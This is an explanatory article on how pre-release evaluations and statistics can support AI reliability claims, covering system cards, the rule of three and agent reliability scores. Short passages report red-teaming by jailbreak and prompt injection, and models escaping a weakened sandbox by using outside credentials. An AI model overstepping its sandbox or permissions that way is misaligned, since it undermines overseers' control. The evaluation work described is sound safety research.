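# Deciding when an AI system is reliable enough to deploy: what evaluation batteries can show, and who should decide

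## From testing what an AI can do to testing whether it can be relied on

Before a company releases an AI system, it tests the system, and someone decides, partly on the results, whether to go ahead. An evaluation is a single test that gives the system tasks, or puts it in situations, and scores what it does. The evaluation battery is the full set of tests, automated and human, run before a release decision. Deployment means putting the system to real use, whether inside the developer's company, with selected customers or with the public. Most of the systems at issue today are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer in words. Many also work as agents, which operate a browser, a file system or a code editor and carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one.

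Tests of AI systems have mostly measured capability, meaning what a system can do at least some of the time. A model that proves a hard theorem in one attempt out of ten is capable of proving it. Reliability is how dependably a system does what its users require under stated conditions of use, so the nine failed attempts matter a great deal to someone who has to act on the proof. The gap between capability and reliability is still visible in the strongest models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a ranking of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and had the best result on the firm's test of factual recall and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). It scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The scale combines how much a model knows with how often it makes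 things up, so 54 is not a percentage of correct answers, but it still leaves the top-ranked model well short of full marks on plain facts.

Definitions of reliability usually start from a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its guidance on AI risk. Under that standard, a product is reliable if it does what is required of it "without failure" over a set period and in specified conditions. A claim that a model is reliable is therefore neither true nor false until someone has stated the task, the conditions, the length of use and what counts as a failure. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters. The model may fail every day if any factual error counts as a failure, but very seldom if only a wrong drug dose counts. It may do well on typed notes and badly on scanned handwriting.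 At one failure in 1,000 letters, a doctor who drafts ten letters a week will meet a failure about once in two years, while a hospital that drafts 500 a day will meet one about every other day.

Robustness is different from reliability, though people often confuse the two. NIST defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses. The discharge-letter model might be reliable in the hospital that tested it but perform poorly in one where the doctors use other abbreviations. That would be a failure of robustness, but the original reliability claim could still be true.

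Reliability may not be a single quantity. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford team that tested more than 500 image-recognition models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. The team scored the models on accuracy with familiar data and with slightly altered data, on noticing when an image was unlike anything in training, on how well their stated confidence matched their results, and on resisting images that an adversary had tampered with. Almost every change to the training improved only one of these scores. Pre-training was the main exception. Models that had first learned a broad, loosely related task became more robust overall, though slightly less accurate on familiar data. These systems are older and much narrower than today's language models, so the numbers do not transfer.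 But the team also worried that a property nobody measured may not have improved at all, however good the measured scores look, and that worry applies to language models too.

### What a pre-release battery contains

Developers usually report their evaluation batteries in a system card, a document they publish with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example because it accompanied the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework.

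Much of such a battery consists of automated test sets. OpenAI gives the model a fixed collection of conversations and computes the share of responses and actions that its safety policies allow. For Astra, these tests covered text, images, requests from users under 18, and tasks in which the model could act through other software. OpenAI ran them on the model without the finished product's filters. It also tested Astra on health questions and on cases in which users had flagged a false statement.

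OpenAI built its main safety set around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A model that fails 5% of these conversations might fail a far smaller share of ordinary ones. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also ran representative prompts, mainly to check that the new model had not become worse in any category that matters for safety.

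Other tests look for behaviour that no user asked for. OpenAI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises with a honeypot, a planted opportunity to do something forbidden, and recorded whether the model left it alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. The comparison between models is informative, but the 3.1% is harder to interpret on its own, because few real tasks combine a weak sandbox with the lack of any legitimate solution.

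Experts who work with a model can judge things that no automatic grader can. To find out how far Mythos 5.2 could help with dangerous biology, Anthropic had teams of specialists use it in research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's card, quotes the results. Of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier Claude model. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the evaluators described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". A multiple-choice test would not have shown that the model could save experts so much time and still have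 such poor judgment.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Some attempt jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model out of its refusals. Others attempt prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or e-mail that an agent will read. OpenAI uses its own attacker models for both, and it brought in Gray Swan, a company that specialises in this work, for further injection tests. In one series of jailbreak tests, the attacker can adapt its approach over several turns, and Astra passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. On OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, the model's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so its failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Roughly one attack in every 480 still succeeds, and attackers can try again with little effort.

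Finally, a small number of people use the model first. OpenAI initially restricted access to Astra within the company, then made it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. Anthropic gives outside testers early access, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. These trials include tasks that no test designer thought of, but they are the weakest evidence in the battery because the company that sells the model chooses which impressions to publish.

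Other developers' batteries are similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers catastrophic risks, cyber capability, everyday harmlessness and the model's conduct as an agent. Its results were mixed. The model withstood prompt injection as well as or better than its predecessor, but it refused malicious requests in agent settings at the lowest rate of the models compared. For biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) usefully separates the evaluations used to decide whether a model has reached a risk level from "additional informational assessments", which provide context.

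### From ranking models to supporting a release

Most of these methods grew out of benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing models. Developers use them mainly to guide development. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training language models, developers use benchmark scores for every training decision, from the mix of data to which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) they ship. For most of these decisions, they only need to know which version scores higher on the same problems, so it hardly matters whether those problems resemble what customers will ask.

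A release test must support a stronger claim: that the system's failure rate in a particular use will stay within a specified limit. NIST calls this goal validation, which means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A benchmark score can contribute only if an argument connects the test problems to that use.

Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best models come to score so close to the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched its hardest section, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's launch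 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%. The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the collection had been corrected in the meantime because 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors, and Astra's score is for the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4.

Correcting the answer key matters more for measuring reliability than for ranking models. All the models are graded with the same faulty key, so the corrections may not change their order. But nobody can measure a 1% failure rate with a key that is wrong more than 1% of the time. A near-perfect score on 43 clean problems is also weak evidence of how Astra will do on the mathematics in an engineer's spreadsheet, where the question is vague and half the data may be missing.

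Recent models have also saturated some security tests, and OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection evaluations for this reason. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

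AISI stressed that such results show only the models' minimum capabilities. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure proves little, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have brought success. A claim of reliability requires an upper limit on how often the system fails. A single failure proves that it can fail, but a run of successes leaves open how often it will fail in future, on inputs that nobody tried. A developer can therefore run an excellent capability testing programme and still have little to tell a customer who wants to know how often the product goes wrong.

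In April 2025 Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *The Second Half*, an early and influential argument that the field would have to shift its attention. For decades, from Deep Blue and AlphaGo to GPT-4, progress had meant new training methods and models. Then reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, began to generalise, and one recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing and olympiad mathematics. Yao thought the scarce skill would now be defining problems worth solving and measuring progress on them, and *The Second Half* predicts that in AI's next phase evaluation "becomes more important than training". He also noted that AI had beaten world champions and passed bar exams while the economy looked much as before. He suspected this was because researchers' test set-ups differ from real-world ones in basic ways.

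The record since then supports part of this. Good tests have become scarce, as AISI's five months of work show. Evaluation also now changes what developers do with a model. OpenAI requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model keeps to its developers' intentions) before staff may use them, and it paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards. It also found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse with GPT-6.2 and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, according to the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

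The claim that evaluation is "more important than training" is harder to defend. OpenAI credits Astra's gains against attackers to new training techniques, and the attacker models that produce its tests also produce training data. OpenAI therefore had to draw half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker kept out of training, to see whether the model had learned anything general. Evaluation and training are now parts of one loop, so it is odd to ask which matters more. Yao was also writing chiefly about what researchers should aim at next, and a test that helps a laboratory choose its next goal may not help anyone decide whether an existing model is fit to release.

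That decision raises two questions that are easy to confuse: what the evidence shows, and who may act on it. Suppose the hospital's tests firmly establish that one letter in 1,000 contains a wrong dose. More test letters would make that figure more precise, but they would not settle whether the rate is acceptable, or whether the developer, the hospital or a health regulator is entitled to accept it on the patients' behalf. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, and observes that analysis can reveal a trade-off without resolving it. Similarly, a regulator's approval adds legitimacy to a release, but an error rate estimated from only thirty test letters is as uncertain after approval as it was before.

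Published cards often don't make clear how test results led to a decision. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stayed below its higher biological-risk threshold, but objects that the company had not made clear what score would have crossed it. Decisions can also visibly diverge from the evidence, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 shortly after releasing it. On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limitations to state that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI kept the model on the market because it judged the remaining uncertainty acceptable for its own product, but a hospital or an insurer reading the same card might judge otherwise.

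## How many tests a reliability claim needs

If a hospital checks thirty discharge letters drafted by a language model and finds no wrong drug doses, the model could still be getting the dose wrong in almost one letter in ten. A short calculation gives this figure, and also the number of tests that any reliability claim needs.

Call the true failure rate p. The model gets any one letter right with probability 1 − p, and if the letters are independent of each other, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

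(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. Here p is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence. For thirty letters, the rule gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%.

Each failure during the test raises the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. The table shows how many trials a tester needs in each case.

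| Highest failure rate to be shown (95% confidence) | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

A hospital that wants to show at most one wrong dose in 1,000 letters therefore has to check 2,995 letters and find no wrong doses. At 500 letters a day, that is six days' output, and someone has to compare every letter with the patient's record. The hospital also has to decide in advance how many letters to check. A tester who keeps adding letters after each failure until the bound looks good enough will pass a bad model more than 5% of the time.

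Drug companies use the same rule when a clinical trial has recorded no case of a side effect that worries them. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug-safety evidence, regulators require them to use 3/n as the upper limit on the risk, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. When a trial has few patients, the limit is high even if the drug never causes the effect. Similarly, the hospital's 9.5% mostly reflects how little it has checked, and the model's real error rate may be close to zero.

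Good systems can fail such a test too. If the model's true failure rate is 0.05%, half of what the hospital permits, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 letters without an error. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is still only 74%. A developer who wants a fair chance of passing has to build a system much better than the limit requires, or run a longer test that allows a few failures.

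GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's test network in all 12 of its attempts, but by the exact equation, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

### Why a large battery proves less than its total suggests

A battery of 3,000 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate, averaged over all uses, is below 0.1%, provided that the trials are independent and the battery contains each kind of use in the proportion in which customers will meet it. If those trials cover 100 kinds of use with 30 trials each, the upper bound on the failure rate for any single kind is much higher, about 9.5%, the same as for the hospital's thirty letters.

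Suppose a model handles 99 of these kinds perfectly but fails in 9% of cases of the hundredth, doses for newborns. Because that kind makes up 1% of the battery, the overall failure rate is 0.09%, within the limit. The battery has about a 6% chance of missing the problem. The newborn ward would then get a model that is wrong about one time in eleven, while the test report would correctly list an average failure rate below one in 1,000. To show a failure rate below 0.1% for each kind separately, the developer would need about 299,500 trials without a failure. Drug-safety staff apply the rule of three separately to age and sex groups for the same reason.

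A tester can keep dividing the cases indefinitely, for example by splitting newborns by weight or by drug. At some point the developer has to argue that two kinds of use are similar enough for results on one to count for the other. That argument may be good, but it depends on knowledge of the model and the task, which the number of trials can't provide.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testers often run each task several times. The repeats show how much the results vary, but a second attempt at a task gives less information about the model's general failure rate than a first attempt at a new one. A standard correction divides the total number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs on the same task. The correlation is 0 when one run gives no information about the next, and 1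 when all runs of a task have the same result.

With 300 tasks, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 trials are worth roughly 545. The bound after a clean run is then about 0.55% instead of 0.1%. More repeats would hardly help, because even a thousand runs per task could not bring the total above 600. (The correction is exact for the uncertainty of an average score and only a rough guide for a clean run.)

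For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran AI agents five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. That makes 825 and 130 runs per model. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, these count as about 275 and 43 independent trials. Results on different tasks can also be correlated. If a test designer produces fifty tasks from one template, a model that misreads the template may fail all fifty.

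### When the permitted failure rate is very low

Aviation engineers faced the same testing problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software doesn't wear out, but its surroundings supply varying inputs, and some of these may trigger a hidden error. They therefore treated failures as random events, much as in the calculation above.

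A system that only just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem. A program's failure rate falls as programmers repeatedly test and repair it, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates that trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. But the system in question receives ten inputs a second, so it must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach that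 rate, and the last error would take about 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, the figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Redundancy looked more promising. Three teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer, so it fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, that happens about three times in a trillion runs. The gain depends on independence, which is a reasonable assumption for electronic parts with separate power supplies but much less so for programmers, who may misunderstand a specification in the same way. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

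Testing can refute independence in this way, but it can't confirm it at the level that matters. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and an engineer who therefore assumed independence would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. An AI developer who uses one language model to check another's answers can make the same error. Models trained on similar text may well share mistakes, and tests that find no shared mistakes show only that they are not very common.

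They concluded that engineers must either accept reliability requirements low enough to verify by testing or give up proving reliability by experiment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way, a limit that Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out in 1993.

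Butler and Finelli found one exception to their result, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. A language model partly fits this description, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also noted that someone has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A model drafts a discharge letter in seconds, but a doctor may need several minutes to check it. The result also matters less for ordinary failures, because testing can feasibly support a limit of 1% or 0.1% per use. Showing that a model gives serious help with a weapon less than once in a billion conversations, however, would require three billion conversations without such help.

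Self-driving cars fall between these cases. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million of them. By the same formula as for the hospital's letters, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. (Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance by more than three quarters.)

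The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the better the cars become, the harder it is to measure how good they are. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

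Testing reliability against more common accidents takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the failure-free distance at 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. By March 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had, by its own count, driven about 221 million miles without a human driver in five American areas. That is still less than the 275 million miles needed for deaths, and Waymo drove them largely while carrying passengers, not in tests before release. As Kalra and Paddock's figures suggest, evidence on injuries came much sooner. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes in Atlanta than its benchmark for human drivers, a statistically significant difference after 5.4 million miles.

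An outside study supports the same conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Yet in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but that inference assumes the cars avoid the worst crashes as well as they avoid ordinary ones.

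### Why ranking takes far fewer tests

AI evaluation is trending towards smaller test sets. The 2024 paper *tinyBenchmarks* showed that about a hundred well-chosen questions can rank language models. That finding doesn't conflict with the table above, because ranking models is a different task from certifying that one is reliable.

If one model answers 60% of questions correctly and another answers 80%, a hundred questions are enough to compare them. The gap is about three times as large as the typical chance variation, so the better model will almost always score higher. But if two models fail 1% and 0.1% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that both will answer all hundred questions correctly, and their scores will be identical even though one fails ten times as often as the other. Even a perfect score would only establish that a model's failure rate is below about 3%.

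A reliability claim also needs different questions from a ranking. A small ranking set works because its questions separate strong models from weak ones, and because a model's success on some questions helps predict its success on others. Designers leave out questions that every good model answers correctly, since these don't help with ranking. But customers worry about rare failures on requests that seem easy. A developer who cuts a battery to a hundred informative questions saves a lot of money when comparing versions of a model, but loses most of the evidence for a reliability claim.

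### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Even when a test run produces no failures, some of the prompts may have come close to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict how a model will behave over many more prompts than its developer can test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that draws a refusal on one attempt may still draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues therefore score each prompt by its probability of drawing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than as a pass or a fail. They estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, for a specific harmful answer, by computing the probability that the model assigns to it.

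Next they convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. They fit the line, extend it to a share of one in n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is their forecast for the worst prompt among n.

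Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, and the worst 0.1% at least one in 1,000. As the prompts become ten times rarer, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce the harmful answer about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time. The developer could make this forecast from the 1,000 test prompts, even though sampling one answer to each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

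To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the actual results in samples of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

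The average error was less impressive, at a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the forecasts that missed must have been very far off. The method did better at predicting how many prompts would cross a given danger level, with average errors of about a factor of six or seven. It also worked for some choices that no attacker had tried to provoke, such as a model picking the option that gave it more power, though only in multiple-choice questions.

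The combined risk from many prompts can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If every prompt has a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, a million prompts will almost certainly produce at least one.

The forecast needs stronger assumptions than the rule of three. Both require test prompts that resemble those in real use, a condition that attackers undermine when they adapt to the model. The forecast also requires the ten worst prompts to lie on the straight part of the curve already, and it has no confidence level. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most a factor of 1,000, because checking it at the scale of real use would take millions or billions of prompts. They think it would hold at that scale. But as Butler and Finelli warned, a model that fits well where failures can be observed may be wrong where they can't, and no feasible experiment would reveal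 the error. A developer can reasonably use the forecast to find and fix weak spots before release, but it can't replace an upper bound in a claim to a customer or regulator.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The calculations so far assume that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic grader catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no recorded failures rises from 3/n to about 3.75/n. Errors in the answer key are worse, because running more trials doesn't reduce their effect.

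Suppose that 2% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A model that matches the key on every question gets at least 2% of them wrong, and a model that is always right scores at most 98%. A model that scores 99% disagrees with the key on 1% of the questions. Its true error rate could be as low as 1% if the key is wrong on all of those questions, or as high as 3% if the key is right on all of them. In general, the true error rate can be as high as the share of disagreements plus the share of wrong answers in the key. If more than 1% of the key is wrong, no score can show that a model is 99% accurate, however many questions the test contains.

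Real benchmarks can be far worse than that. In a 2025 check cited by Rabanser and colleagues, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. Some had a wrong reference answer, and others had ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that every agent's accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. A wrong answer key can also make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident, and the agents' confidence matched their results better on the sound tasks.

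Checking only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key would take less work than checking the whole key, but it would miss mistakes that the model and the key share. Rabanser and colleagues cite Vendrow and colleagues (2025), who worked with cleaned benchmarks, for the broader finding that popular benchmarks measure capability but not reliability.

But cleaning leaves only 26 tasks, and even a perfect score on those is compatible with a failure rate of about 11%. Someone who wants to show a rate of at most 1% has to write and verify at least 273 more tasks.

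## Measuring reliability apart from average success

Two agents can both complete 90% of the tasks in a test and still be very different for a customer to work with. Suppose an erratic agent succeeds on each task with probability 0.9, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If a tester runs each task once, the two agents will have about the same failure rate and the same upper bound on it.

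The difference appears when the tester repeats each task. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. For the erratic agent, pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and pass@5 is 0.99999. For the steady agent, both are 0.90. Pass@k therefore measures capability, while pass^k is closer to what a customer needs to know.

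Outcome consistency puts the difference into a single number. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its results vary from run to run with a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)^2

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The erratic agent scores 0.64 and the steady agent scores 1.

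A hospital can plan around the steady agent once staff know where it fails. If it makes mistakes in every letter based on scanned handwriting, doctors can write those letters themselves and trust the rest. With the erratic agent, any letter might contain an error, so doctors have to check all of them.

But the erratic agent is the better choice when it's easy to spot errors and try again. A programmer who can test each piece of code will almost always get a working version within five tries. Even without such a test, a majority vote over five independent attempts at a question with one right answer would be correct 99.1% of the time. The steady agent would go on failing the same tenth of tasks. Retrying doesn't help, however, when a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account.

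Random errors also compound within a single task. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.5% per step, it completes 61%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the task. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back, which improves their chances, but they may also build on it and make more mistakes.

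### Twelve measures in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University released their study in February 2026 and revised it for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial process control, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve scores, each from 0 to 1.

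The consistency score gives equal weight to how consistent an agent's outcomes, actions and resource use are across runs of the same task. Actions are measured by two scores. One compares the mix of actions, such as searches and file edits, and the other compares their order by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A resource score compares the time, money and calls to other software that each run used. An agent whose resource use typically varies by half its average would get a resource score of e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

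Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy, and capping the result at 1. They do this for software faults, a reformatted working environment and rephrased instructions.

Predictability depends on how confident the agent says it is. After each task, it rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and three scores compare these ratings with the results:

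- Calibration measures whether the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.
- Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

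An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is the only measure of predictability used in the overall result.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, for the damage an agent does while carrying out a legitimate task. They leave out deliberate attacks. A language model judges whether the agent broke a rule, for example by changing a booking without permission, and how serious the worst violation was. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the formula is

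safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave out safety because the worst harm tends to come from rare events. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% would score 0.99 for safety, and including that figure would raise its average. The researchers therefore report safety separately, with a hard constraint against any decline.

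That choice makes it unwise to quote the overall score alone. On Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, part of the study's online results, this early Anthropic model has an overall reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench, the simulated airline service desk. It completed only 20.5% of the tasks and broke at least one rule in 64% of the tasks. Its robustness was 0.98 because that score compares a model only with its own normal accuracy, and accuracy that is already low has little room to fall. Its outcome consistency was 0.76, mostly because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. GPT-5.2 completed three times as many tasks but was hardly more consistent, scoring 0.80 on Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

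### What the scores show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on the 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks, then changed the conditions in three separate rounds. In the first, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite every instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In the second, each call to outside software had a 20% chance of failing, through problems such as timeouts and server errors. In the third, they altered date formats and the names of data fields without changing the content.

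Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Two Google models released eleven months apart show how uneven the changes were. The values come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

| | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
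| Accuracy | 52.5% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Calibration | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

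Accuracy and reliability scores need to be compared with care because their scales behave differently. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the least reliable agent scores 0.69 with an accuracy of 16.7%, and the most reliable scores 0.87 with an accuracy of 74.6%. The rise in reliability looks small, but even a very weak agent scores 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. The better agent closes 58% of the gap between the weaker agent's reliability and a perfect score, and 70% of the same gap in accuracy. By this measure, reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less than in the raw scores.

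Sampling error could also explain part of the ten-point gap between the two Gemini models on the 26 τ-bench tasks. If the five runs of a task are as strongly correlated as the previous section assumed, the standard error of a model's accuracy on these tasks is about six percentage points.

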